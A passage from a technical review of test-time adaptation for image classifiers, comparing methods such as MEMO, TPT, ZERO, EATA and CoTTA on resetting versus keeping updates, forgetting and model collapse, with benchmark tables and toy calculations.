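| No adaptation | 76.7 | 63.9 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 73.9 |
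| Statistics from one image | 71.4 | 61.1 | 48.0 | 51.1 | 74.4 |
| Averaging over views | 77.9 | 61.3 | 53.0 | 49.0 | 68.9 |
| MEMO | 69.9 | 58.8 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 69.8 |

MEMO improves ResNet-50 by 6.8 points on ImageNet-C, and 5.3 of those points come from the single-image statistics that MEMO includes. RVT gains more, and much less of its gain comes from the statistics.

Averaging made both networks worse on ImageNet-C, probably because AugMix distorts images that are already corrupted. MEMO learns from the distorted copies but classifies the original, which may be why it avoids this problem. On ImageNet-A, averaging was slightly better than MEMO for RVT, but MEMO was better for a much larger network that Facebook had trained on Instagram photographs. MEMO reduced that network's error from 54.9% to 43.2%, while averaging reduced it to 49.1%. On the CIFAR-10 test sets, the two methods performed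 almost equally well.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agreement between views caused the gain. They replaced the entropy of the average prediction with the average of the views' separate entropies, which doesn't directly reward agreement. With this change, RVT scored 41.2 on ImageNet-C, 44.2% on ImageNet-R and 69.7% on ImageNet-A, all within 0.6 of MEMO's results. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on many altered copies through shared weights, as in the example of photographs A and B.

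With three or more classes, MEMO's loss doesn't always push the views towards agreement. In *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) derive the conditions under which it fails to. Suppose classes a, b and c have probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 when averaged over the views, but 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35 in one view. Class a has the highest average probability, but the gradient step pushes this view further towards b because most of the view's remaining probability is on c, which has a lower average probability than b.

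### Tuning the prompt of a vision-language model

CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned images, classifies images without a fixed list of classes. One encoder turns the image into a vector, and another does the same for a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class. CLIP predicts the class whose phrase vector is most similar to the image vector.

Shu and colleagues introduced test-time prompt tuning (TPT) in 2022. It applies MEMO's loss to this model but trains only the four vectors that represent the words "a photo of a" in the text encoder's input, which contain 2,048 numbers in total. TPT makes 64 views of the image by randomly cropping and flipping it. Some crops miss the object, so TPT keeps only the 10% of views whose predictions have the lowest entropy, averages their probabilities and takes one gradient step to reduce the entropy of the average. It classifies the original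 image with the new vectors, then restores the old ones.

*A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that TPT improves accuracy by 3.6% on average. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran TPT and more than 20 other methods in a shared codebase and found that TPT gained 2.7 points on four natural distribution shifts.

### Whether the gradient step beats averaging

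*Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Farina, Franchi and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZERO, which uses the same views as TPT but takes no gradient step. ZERO keeps the most confident views and predicts the class most often ranked first among them. The rationale is that minimising the entropy of the average prediction mostly strengthens the class already ahead, so that class can be used directly.

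Farina and colleagues support this with a proposition about when the class with the highest average probability stays the same after the update. Its condition reduces to that class keeping an average probability above zero, which is always true of CLIP's probabilities, so the condition cannot identify the cases in which the answer would change. Their measurements on ImageNet and four shifted versions of it are better evidence, because they show that the update mostly did not change which class ranked highest.

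MTA, from *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models* (2024), also avoids gradient steps on the model. It looks for the region where the views' image vectors are most concentrated. The table gives some of Huang and colleagues' accuracy figures for one CLIP model. The natural shifts are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

| Method | What the gradient step changes | Natural shifts, accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C, accuracy (%) |
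|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unadapted | No step | 57.20 | 25.51 |
| TPT | Prompt vectors | 59.91 | 25.55 |
| ZERO | No step | 60.93 | 22.95 |
| MTA | No step | 60.77 | 25.42 |
| TPS | A shift for each class's text vector | 63.01 | 27.43 |
| BATCLIP | Normalisation or encoder parameters | 57.46 | 30.91 |

ZERO and MTA both beat TPT on the natural shifts. In one experiment, increasing TPT's steps from one to 20 raised its accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1%, but took 15 times as long. The one-step accuracy is close to TPT's score on ImageNet-A, where ZERO reaches 56.1% without any steps.

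Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured how each stage of the procedure affected accuracy on ImageNet-A, holding the other stages fixed. Selecting the confident views raised accuracy by 18.94 points, and averaging them raised it by 2.13. The gradient step changed it by −0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

The factor p_j(1 − p_j) in the gradient partly explains this. It is 0.25 for a view with p_j = 0.5 but only about 0.01 for a view with p_j = 0.99, so a filter that selects the most confident views keeps those that contribute least to the update. The optimiser also discards information about gradient size. TPT restarts AdamW for every image, and AdamW's first step moves each parameter by about the same amount. Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that the resulting step was nearly perpendicular to the direction of steepest descent.

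They also tested MEMO's gradient step with two groups of parameters and a wide range of learning rates. The step did not improve the averaged prediction in any of 54 configurations. This is consistent with the gains for RVT, because Zhang and colleagues compared MEMO's prediction for the original image after the update with the averaged prediction before it. The step may carry information from the views into the prediction for the original image without improving the average.

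Selecting views by confidence has limits too. When CLIP's average prediction across views was wrong but at least one view was right, entropy ranked a correct view above an incorrect one only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. Sukumar and Thayasiyam also favoured larger crops, using crop sizes already available to the program. This raised average accuracy over 15 datasets by about one point, though they tuned two settings for this rule and none for the entropy rule.

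Gradient steps can still be worthwhile for CLIP if they change other parameters, as the results for TPS and BATCLIP show. TPS beat ZERO by about two points on the natural shifts, but it also depended on selection and lost 7.8 points when Huang and colleagues removed the confidence filter. On ImageNet-C, TPT gained almost nothing and ZERO did worse than the unadapted model, perhaps because every view of a noisy image is noisy. BATCLIP gained 5.4 points on ImageNet-C but only 0.3 on the natural shifts.

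## Resetting after each input or keeping the updates

TPT resets its prompt vectors to their original values after every image, whereas Tent keeps its updated scales and shifts for the next batch. Almost any label-free loss can be used either way. In the original rotation experiments, keeping the updates reduced error far more than resetting did. On some streams of inputs, however, keeping the updates does worse than not adapting at all.

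### The two rules

Let U(θ; x) be the parameters that result from a few label-free gradient steps on input x, starting from θ. For a source model with parameters θ₀ and inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the rules are:

- per-input reset: θ_t = U(θ₀; x_t);
- online adaptation: θ_t = U(θ_{t−1}; x_t), starting from θ₀ for the first input.

The prediction is f(x_t; θ_t) whether the parameters are reset after each input or the updates are kept. Sun and colleagues tried both, taking ten gradient steps per image when they reset the parameters and one when they kept the updates.

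With a reset, the adapted parameters depend only on the current input. A photograph gets the same answer whatever came before it, apart from the effect of random crops, and the method does not assume that neighbouring inputs share a shift. This independence holds only if nothing else carries over. Batch-normalisation statistics computed over several people's images, for example, would make their answers depend on each other even if the weights reset. The disadvantage of resetting is that adapting to 999 foggy photographs does not help with the thousandth. A server handling many requests at once also needs separate adapted weights for each.

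Online adaptation makes each answer depend on all the earlier inputs and their order. Sun and colleagues assume that the shift stays the same or changes smoothly. A lot of later work drops that assumption. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, define a setting in which the distribution changes repeatedly and without notice, and the model never resets. They name two main risks, forgetting what the source model knew and accumulating errors.

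If several people share one adapted model, one person's inputs can also change another person's answers. *Beyond Clean Data* (2026) measures a similar effect in time-series data by adapting a model on a stream that includes noisy samples and scoring it only on the ordinary ones.

In published results labelled "episodic" or "reset", the model is often neither reset after each input nor left to keep all its updates. In *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026), the episodic protocol restores the source weights at the start of each corruption type but keeps the updates from image to image within it. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) describes two standard protocols, one that resets the model at every change of corruption and one that runs continuously. Information about when the corruption changes is available in a benchmark but usually not in deployment, so results that rely on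 these resets can make online adaptation look safer than it is.

### When an update harms the next input

Interference occurs when an update that suits one input makes the model worse on a later one. For a small step on x₁, the main loss on x₂ changes by about

−η⟨∇ℓ_s(x₁), ∇ℓ_m(x₂)⟩.

If the inner product is negative, the loss on x₂ rises. The gradient theorem compares the two gradients on the same input, so an update can satisfy the theorem's condition on x₁ and still increase the loss on x₂.

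Suppose a stream alternates between foggy and noisy images, and the model can adjust only one number, b, which starts at 0. Foggy images need b = 1, noisy images need b = −1, and each update moves b halfway to the value that the current image needs. This setup favours adaptation, because every update helps the image that caused it. The table shows how far b is from the right value when the model makes its prediction, after a long stream.

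| Stream | No adaptation | Reset | Keep, update first | Keep, predict first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog only | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fog and noise alternating | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| First noisy image after a long run of fog | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

On the alternating stream, keeping the updates is worse than resetting. It is also worse than not updating at all if the model predicts before it updates, as Tent does by default. The harm after a switch is temporary because the distance halves with each further image. If the model updates before it predicts, keeping the updates beats resetting on average once fog and noise come in runs of four or more images.

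Real shifts are rarely exact opposites, and some are similar enough for updates to transfer. *DPCore* (2024) adapts a model by learning a prompt, a small set of added input vectors, for each kind of shift. A prompt learned on Gaussian noise gave an error of 40.4% on shot noise, compared with 39.9% for one learned on shot noise itself. Alternating between those two corruptions should therefore cause little interference.

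### What keeping the updates gained

On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, keeping the updates lowered average error to 20.4%, compared with 31.0% with a reset and 33.3% for joint training alone. Keeping them beat joint training by more than 10 points on many of the corruptions. Sun and colleagues reported that it contributed more than 24 points on the three kinds of noise and 38 on pixelation. But on clean images, keeping the updates gave an error of 8.2%, slightly higher than the 7.9% with a reset.

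On ImageNet-C, keeping the updates more than tripled accuracy on many corruptions. Accuracy had risen a good deal after 10,000 images and was still rising near the end of the 50,000. On the original ImageNet images, accuracy showed no visible trend over the same number of updates.

These test sets favoured keeping the updates. Each one contained a single corruption at a single severity, so every image was evidence of the shift affecting all the others. Sun and colleagues also shuffled the images, which prevented long runs of one class from biasing the model towards that class. Shuffling is a reasonable way to keep an accidental ordering from affecting the results, but people seldom take photographs in random order.

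Keeping the updates helped much less when the images had less in common. On the video frames of VID-Robust, accuracy was 63.8% with a reset after each input and 64.3% with the updates kept, a difference of five or six frames out of 1,109. The test used one frame per clip, so consecutive inputs didn't usually show the same scene.

In one experiment, Sun and colleagues relaxed the assumption of a constant shift by steadily increasing the noise through the CIFAR-10 test set, from severity 1 to severity 5. Error rose for every method, but more slowly for the online version than for joint training, and the online version also did better than resetting. This supports the claim that the online version can handle a shift that changes during the stream, at least if the shift keeps the same cause and only grows stronger.

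They also compared online adaptation with an unsupervised domain adaptation method that had the entire unlabelled test set during training. Online adaptation had seen only the images up to the current one, but its average error was 20.4%, compared with 22.6% for domain adaptation, and it had lower error on 13 of the 15 corruptions. The exceptions were contrast and impulse noise. On impulse noise, online adaptation had an error of 30.6% and domain adaptation 20.8%.

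Sun and colleagues' explanation is that domain adaptation has to find features that work for both clean and corrupted images, while the online version can forget the clean ones. They also weren't worried about forgetting earlier test images, since the model had already classified them and would train on them again if they came back. Forgetting may not explain the whole difference, because the domain-adaptation network also had 0.8 points more error on clean images, where there was no corruption to specialise in. It may have been a somewhat weaker classifier.

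### A short memory for video

Video is a more natural case for keeping updates, because consecutive frames look alike. In *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) took a segmentation network trained on still images and adapted it to each video by masked reconstruction. Each update starts from the previous frame's weights and uses a training batch drawn from a sliding window of the latest 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds. One gradient step per frame is enough. The method resets the weights to the source model's values before the next video.

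The table separates the two kinds of memory. COCO-Videos scores measure how well the network picks out individual objects, and KITTI-STEP scores measure how much its predicted regions overlap with the correct ones.

| Method | COCO-Videos | KITTI-STEP, validation | KITTI-STEP, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 16.5 | 53.5 | 52.5 |
| Reset after each frame | 35.4 | 53.6 | 52.5 |
| Window of frames, weights reset | 35.7 | 53.6 | 52.5 |
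| Weights kept, no window | 36.1 | 54.3 | 54.4 |
| Weights kept, with window | 37.6 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| One model trained on the whole video | 33.6 | 53.2 | 51.2 |

On COCO-Videos, adapting to the current frame accounted for 18.9 of the 21.1 points gained, and memory added the other 2.2. On KITTI-STEP, adapting with a reset gained almost nothing, with or without the window. Keeping the weights alone produced the full gain on the test videos but less than half of it on the validation videos, where adding the window produced the rest. COCO-Videos has only three videos of about five minutes each, so its large gains may not be typical.

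Training on the whole video did worse than resetting after every frame, even though the whole-video model saw future frames and the researchers used its test score to choose when to stop training. A frame from ten steps earlier probably shows the same room, but one from 200 steps earlier may show the street outside. When Wang, Sun and colleagues shuffled the frames of the KITTI-STEP validation videos, online adaptation did worse than the unadapted model. Shuffling did not affect the version that resets after each frame, because it carries no updates from one frame to the next.

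They also derive a rule for the length k of the window. Let d be the most that consecutive frames can differ, c the rate at which the main gradient can change with the picture, and σ² the variance of the difference between the auxiliary and main gradients. Up to a constant factor, the expected excess loss is at most

k²c²d² + σ²/k.

The first term grows with k because older frames are less relevant, and the second shrinks because averaging over more frames reduces noise. The sum is smallest at k = (σ²/(2c²d²))^(1/3). If this gives 16 frames for a slow scene, it gives about ten for a scene that changes twice as fast.

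This explains why a window can be too long, but the assumptions are strong. The auxiliary gradient must equal the main gradient apart from errors that average to zero, and those errors must be unrelated from frame to frame for the second term to fall as 1/k. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so their errors are probably nearly identical too. Wang, Sun and colleagues chose a window of 16 frames by trying different lengths on labelled validation videos, and a longer window would have worked better on COCO-Videos.

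Even when a model trains only on a window of recent frames, its weights still carry the effect of every earlier update. Modi and colleagues try to undo part of that effect. Their system stores each frame's features from before the model adapted to that frame. When the frame leaves the window, a gradient step moves the model's current features for it back towards the stored ones. The full system scored 45.1 on COCO-Videos and 59.5 on the KITTI-STEP test videos, and took 0.7 seconds per frame, compared with 4.1 for the 2023 method. It also uses next-frame prediction and skips unsurprising frames, so undoing old updates may account for only part of the improvement.

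### Resetting when something changes

Another compromise is to keep the updates until they seem to have stopped helping. In 2022 Volpi and colleagues proposed counting how many classes the adapted model and the source model predict, and resetting when the two counts differ too much. Wang, Sun and colleagues added this rule to a self-training method on the KITTI-STEP test videos, and the method's score fell slightly, from 54.0 to 53.6. *RDUMB++* bases its resets on drift in the entropy of the predictions and in their KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

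Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, average the model's logits over each batch and convert the average into class probabilities. Their method resets part of the model when these probabilities are more concentrated on a few classes than a running average of past batches. It resets only the layers nearest the output, and more of them when the concentration is further above that average. The earlier layers keep their updates. This test detects a problem in the model's predictions, which a new shift may or may not have caused.

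They tested it on ImageNet images whose corruptions fade into one another, including a version in which each corruption lasted for a random time. The table gives accuracy at the hardest level for ROID, an online method that keeps mixing its weights with those of the source model.

| Method | Regular changes, accuracy (%) | Random durations, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROID | 9.6 | 16.5 |
| ROID with full resets at fixed intervals | 14.0 | 16.0 |
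| ROID with triggered partial resets | 21.2 | 21.6 |

Resetting at fixed intervals helped when the corruptions changed on a regular schedule but did slight harm when they lasted for random durations. Replacing partial resets with full ones lowered average accuracy over the three levels of difficulty from 38.3% to 35.4%.

The reset trigger doesn't seem to need to be very precise. When Lim and colleagues lowered its threshold so that it also reset models that were adapting correctly, the models' accuracy improved. They argue that a batch with very concentrated predictions produces a biased update even when the model is adapting correctly, so a reset is still worthwhile.

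### Separate adapters for separate shifts

A reset removes interference by discarding earlier updates, so the program has to adapt again if the same shift, such as fog, returns. A program can instead store one set of updates for each kind of shift. *ReservoirTTA* (Vray, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) groups incoming images by features of their visual style and sends each group to its own model, which adapts only to that group. *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) saves only a vector of 2,304 numbers, about 0.009 MB, whenever it detects a shift, and reuses the vector if similar images return.

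Using a separate model for each shift prevents updates for one shift from interfering with those for another, but each model can still learn from its own wrong predictions. Lim and colleagues added ReservoirTTA to ETA, a method based on entropy minimisation. At the medium level of their benchmark, the combination reached 42.0% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for full resets at fixed intervals. At the hardest level, it reached 1.2%, compared with 9.8% for the fixed resets.

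### Streams that mix several shifts

The hardest streams for online adaptation have no runs of inputs from the same distribution. In *Ramen*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a phone's photo gallery, where pictures taken in different weather and light sit side by side. They adapted CLIP to a stream that interleaved all 15 corruptions, and to another that interleaved the six visual styles of DomainNet, which include photographs, paintings and sketches.

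| Method | CIFAR-10-C, accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unadapted | 61.3 | 37.1 | 41.6 | 55.6 |
| Tent | 66.9 | 41.2 | 46.7 | 55.7 |
| RoTTA | 71.4 | 41.1 | 45.4 | 56.2 |
| Ramen | 72.7 | 46.1 | 49.2 | 57.1 |

When shifts were mixed, most existing methods were less accurate than when they adapted to one shift at a time. Tent still gained four to six points on the corruptions, perhaps because different corruptions need partly the same correction, but it gained almost nothing on DomainNet.

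The results for Tent are probably better than a user would get, because Bao and colleagues searched for the best learning rate separately for mixed and unmixed streams. On ImageNet-C, Tent's rate was 20 times lower for the mixed stream. Part of that reduction compensates for the larger number of updates in one long stream, but someone without labels wouldn't know how far to reduce the rate. Ramen used the same settings for both kinds of stream.

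Ramen resets the model after each prediction but stores the entropy gradients of earlier images. For each new image, it finds similar earlier images, taking equal numbers from each predicted class, and averages their gradients. It uses that average to update the source model's normalisation parameters, then makes its prediction. On CIFAR-100-C, 40.9% of the retrieved images had the same corruption as the current one, compared with 6.7% for a random choice. Many of the others had a related corruption, such as shot noise for an image with Gaussian noise.

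Bao and colleagues use a simplified two-class model to explain why mixing corruption types is harmful. In this model, one step of entropy minimisation changes the weight on feature h from 1 to 1 + ηd²M, where η is the step size and d is the difference between the two classes' text vectors on that feature. M is the average of p(1 − p)v² over the images, where v is the feature's value and p is the probability of one class. They argue that features indicating the type of corruption vary more in a mixture, which makes M larger for those features, so adaptation wrongly strengthens them.

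But M depends on the average square of the feature, not on how much it varies. A feature that is 1 on every noisy image and 0 on every clear one has an average square of 1 in an all-noise stream and 0.5 in an even mixture. Ignoring the factor p(1 − p), the formula therefore implies that the mixture would strengthen the feature less than the all-noise stream. The argument works if the features average zero over the images used for the update, but CLIP's normalisation layers don't ensure this.

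Mixing domains causes a more direct problem in networks with batch normalisation, since they compute one mean and variance for images that need different corrections. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) describes a stream in which half of the images come from domains the model has already trained on. The adapted statistics then describe the mixture instead of the new domain. Vision transformers don't store such statistics, so they avoid this problem.

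The best method for mixed streams may depend on the network. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) tested a ResNet-50 on batches containing several corruptions, and RoTTA was about 11 points behind DeYO. With CLIP, RoTTA came closest to Ramen on CIFAR-10-C.

Resetting Ramen's weights doesn't make its answers independent of earlier images, because it still uses gradients stored from them. The same photograph can therefore get a different answer later in the stream, or after another user has sent similar pictures. In the CIFAR-100-C experiment, the stored gradients take up about 6 GB of GPU memory.

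## Forgetting and collapse when updates accumulate

Keeping updates from one input to the next can damage a model in two ways. Forgetting means the adapted model has become less accurate on data like its original training data. Collapse means it gives the same few answers whatever the input, which makes it useless on the current data too. A model can forget without collapsing. For example, a model adapted to fog may classify clear photographs worse than before and still be the best model available for fog.

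Some papers use "collapse" more loosely. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) applies it to any adapted model that is less accurate than the source model. Such a model may still give varied answers, and a few hundred ordinary inputs might be enough to repair it, whereas a model that gives the same answer to every input is much harder to repair.

### A test that tells them apart

One can find out which failure has occurred by stopping the updates and comparing the adapted model with the source model on two labelled test sets, one of original data and one of data with the current shift. Neither set should include images the model has adapted to.

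| Accuracy on original data | Accuracy on current data | Answers on current data | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | Higher | Varied | Successful adaptation |
| Lower | Higher | Varied | Forgetting |
| Lower | Lower | Varied | Harmful updates, but no collapse yet |
| Near chance | Near chance | One or a few classes | Collapse |

The third column matters because low accuracy alone could just mean that the data are hard. The column is informative only if the test set contains a good mix of classes.

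Average accuracy over a stream is a poor substitute for this test because it can hide a late collapse. Suppose a model gets 70% of the first 8,000 images right, then collapses and gets 10% of the last 2,000. Its average is 58%, so it appears to improve on a source model that scores 50%. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) therefore kept 20% of each set of medical images out of adaptation and tested the final model on them.

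A related measure is the negative flip rate, the share of inputs that the source model classifies correctly and the adapted model gets wrong. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) use it in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* to track the loss of source knowledge. It can reveal damage that accuracy hides, since a model that fixes 20 answers in every hundred and breaks five still gains 15 points of accuracy. But they calculate the rate on the shifted images, so it doesn't directly measure forgetting of the original data.

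### Is forgetting harmless?

Sun and colleagues weren't worried about forgetting, since the model can train again on any input that comes back. They added that joint training on both tasks should limit how much of its training set the network forgets. Their online version's accuracy stayed steady on clean images, but that stream was clean throughout, so it didn't test whether the model remains accurate on them after adapting to a shift.

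A stream that goes from clear weather to fog and back is a better test. Suppose again that the model adjusts one number, b, and that each update moves b halfway to the best value for the current image. That value is 0 for clear images, which is where the source model starts, and 1 for foggy images. If the model predicts before it updates, its errors on the foggy images are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to about 2. When the clear weather returns, the same errors recur on images the source model would have handled perfectly. The total is about 4, compared with 1 per foggy image for a model that never adapts. Keeping the updates therefore gives a lower total error if the fog lasts for at least four images.

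Sun and colleagues' view is therefore reasonable if the model recovers quickly and the shifts last a while. But recovery can be slow in real networks. Press, Schneider and colleagues found that an entropy-based method needed about 12,500 images to reach its best accuracy on a new corruption. If recovery takes about as long when the photographs become clear again, the adapted model would give worse answers on thousands of them than the source model would have.

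The toy example also assumes that updates on clear images return the model to where it started, but entropy minimisation only rewards confidence and has no mechanism for this. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that models adapted to corrupted images were consistently less accurate on clean ones than the original model. They argue that this matters because real streams usually contain both clean and corrupted images.

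Lim and colleagues tested the effect of recurring shifts by cycling 20 times through four corruptions of ImageNet and, separately, through four visual styles of ImageNet-D109, a 109-class dataset. The table shows accuracy in the first and last cycles.

| Method | Corruptions, visit 1 (%) | Corruptions, visit 20 | Styles, visit 1 | Styles, visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 3.1 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
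| ETA | 30.6 | 35.8 | 41.2 | 34.2 |
| CoTTA | 18.8 | 37.2 | 41.8 | 40.6 |
| SAR | 24.4 | 34.9 | 40.9 | 33.1 |

On the corruptions, the models did better on the last visit than on the first, so adapting to the other three had done no lasting harm. On the visual styles, ETA and SAR lost most of their gains, and retraining on familiar inputs did not restore them. Both still did slightly better than the source model, so they had not collapsed. Lim and colleagues suspect that the smaller number of classes makes skewed predictions more likely.

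### How a model collapses

Entropy is zero when a model gives a single class a probability of 1 for each input, whether it picks the right class each time or always picks the same one, such as "geyser". Minimising entropy can lead to either result, depending mostly on where the model starts.

A two-class example shows how. The source model gives a logit of 2 to every image of class 1 and −2 to every image of class 2, and the classes are equally common. A positive logit means class 1. A shift then adds s to every logit, and the model can adapt only by adding a number b to all of them, so the ideal correction is b = −s. The entropy gradient from an image with logit z pushes b by z p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of class 1.

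| Shift s | Logits | Push from class 1 images | Push from class 2 images | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and −1 | 0.136 up | 0.197 down | Shift corrected |
| 1.7 | 3.7 and −0.3 | 0.087 up | 0.073 down | Everything becomes class 1 |
| 2.2 | 4.2 and 0.2 | 0.061 up | 0.050 up | Everything becomes class 1 |

Entropy minimisation completely undoes shifts below about 1.62, but it makes larger shifts worse with every step. In the middle row, adaptation lowers the source model's accuracy from 100% to 50%. Once the class 2 images cross zero, they push upwards too, and nothing in the loss can move them back.

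Nielen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. They argue that a distribution shift moves the features of some classes across the decision boundary, so that classes merge and the network predicts one of them too often, even before adaptation. Entropy minimisation then tightens the merged group instead of separating it. They trained one network on breast-tissue images from a single hospital and a second on ImageNet, then compared the most overpredicted class's share of predictions before and after adaptation.

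| Test images | Class | True share (%) | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet-C, moderate Gaussian noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet-C, severe fog | Geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |

Nielen and colleagues say that entropy minimisation amplifies this bias, but it nearly removed the bias for hospital 4. The results fit a tipping point better than a general tendency to amplify. In practice, collapse could mean missed tumours, as the adapted model classified every tumour from hospital 5 as normal tissue.

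To counter imbalanced predictions, DSBR gives each input's entropy a weight of 1/(K × P), where K is the number of classes and P is the share of recent predictions that went to the input's predicted class. If 85% of predictions are "normal", those images get a weight of 0.59 and the "tumour" images get 3.33. Averaged over all pairs of hospitals, DSBR raised accuracy from 87.4% to 96.5%, while Tent reached 87.9% and fell to chance on a substantial share of the pairs. This is good evidence that the imbalance helps cause collapse and doesn't only result from it. However, the weights favour predicting each class equally often, which may be wrong for a clinic where tumours are rare.

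### Why accuracy rises before it falls

Collapse often follows a period of improvement. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps on each of many corrupted datasets. They tracked how tightly the images clustered in feature space and how far those clusters lay from the average features of the training classes.

The clusters tightened in both phases. They stayed close to the training classes in the first phase, when accuracy rose, but drifted away in the second, when accuracy fell. Clustering improved in more than 98% of cases across both phases, so tight clusters don't guarantee correct answers. In the second phase, the change in the clusters' distance from the training classes correlated with the change in accuracy at −0.79. The length of the first phase varied by dataset, and measuring the drift requires training data that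 users often lack.

They also tested the common explanation that entropy minimisation works because the model learns from its correct answers. Before adapting to Gaussian noise, they removed every image that the model already classified correctly. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they removed nothing. Even when they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses, accuracy rose by 7.9 points.

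Wrong predictions don't always produce harmful updates. Sharpening predictions for a group of similar images may improve the features they share with other images, even if the model gives the group the wrong label. Updates become dangerous when they keep merging groups or moving them away from the features the classifier learned to recognise.

Su, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, found that Tent and self-training on pseudo-labels got worse after only 10,000 to 20,000 ImageNet-C images with Gaussian blur. They attribute this to confirmation bias, in which a model trains on its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them. The decline probably began sooner than their graph suggests, because it shows the average error since the start of the stream, which rises only once the current error exceeds that average. But they let each method retrain several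 times on a queue of recent images, which may have sped up the decline.

Su and colleagues also ran Tent on a vision transformer with CIFAR-10-C. Tent reduced the error on 13 of the 15 corruptions, often by a lot, but raised it from about 24.5% to about 61% on Gaussian noise and impulse noise. The source model had done worst on those two corruptions, as one would expect if there is a tipping point.

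Press, Schneider and colleagues found that the adapted weights kept growing during entropy minimisation, which might be expected, since scaling up the numbers that produce predictions is an easy way to make them more confident. But the sharp increase came only after accuracy had collapsed, too late to be a useful warning sign.

### EATA: filtering inputs and protecting important weights

Niu, Wu and colleagues designed EATA to make Tent cheaper and to reduce forgetting. It uses two filters and a penalty. The first filter drops uncertain predictions and gives the remaining ones a weight of

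exp(E₀ − E),

where E is the prediction's entropy and E₀ is a threshold. With 1,000 classes, E₀ is usually 0.4 × ln 1000, or about 2.76. A prediction with an entropy of 1 then gets a weight of 5.8, one with an entropy of 2.5 gets 1.3, and one with an entropy of 3 gets none. The second filter drops an image if its predicted probabilities are too similar to a running average of earlier ones. This saves computation, and it probably also limits how far one popular class can dominate the updates.

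The penalty keeps the adapted parameters θᵢ close to their source values θᵢ°:

Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ°)².

The importance ωᵢ is the Fisher information, which is large if a small change in the parameter would strongly affect the model's predictions on original data. A parameter with an importance of 0.1 can move ten times as far as one with an importance of 10 for the same penalty. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), the method calculates these values once, before adaptation, using the model's own predictions as labels. It therefore needs a small set of inputs from the original distribution, but no labelled training data.

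Press, Schneider and colleagues compared EATA with ETA, the same method without the penalty. On 750,000 images covering the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in turn, the penalty lowered average accuracy from 43.8% to 41.8%. On a medium-difficulty stream ten times as long, it raised accuracy from 1.1% to 35.4%. Niu, Wu and colleagues had introduced the penalty to prevent forgetting by keeping the model near the source model, but this turned out to be at least as important for preventing collapse.

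The case for the entropy filter is less clear. Niu, Wu and colleagues found that training on high-entropy images reduced accuracy. But Press and colleagues tried removing images according to their entropy, on the same type and severity of noise, and concluded that an image's entropy matters less than researchers had assumed. EATA's accuracy also fell almost to chance when Press, Schneider and colleagues raised the filter's threshold to 0.7 × ln 1000.

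### CoTTA: an averaged teacher and random restoration

Wang and colleagues introduced CoTTA in 2022 for streams whose distribution keeps changing. After each step of the student, the teacher's weights become

θ_teacher ← 0.999 θ_teacher + 0.001 θ_student.

CoTTA also resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their source values at every step, so each weight is reset about once every 1,000 steps on average.

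The averaged teacher gradually moves away from the source model. If we ignore the random restoration, the source model's share of the teacher is 0.999ⁿ after n steps, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including whatever they learned from the teacher's mistakes.

Sójka and colleagues tested whether this matters by freezing the teacher at its source weights. They used the learning objectives from CoTTA and a similar method, AdaContrast, without other safeguards. AdaContrast's objective is contrastive, like the auxiliary task in TTT++. CCC is the long stream from *RDumb*, and the student makes the predictions.

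| Objective and teacher | ImageNet-C once, accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C 20 times | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| CoTTA's, averaged teacher | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| CoTTA's, frozen teacher | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| AdaContrast's, averaged teacher | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| AdaContrast's, frozen teacher | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

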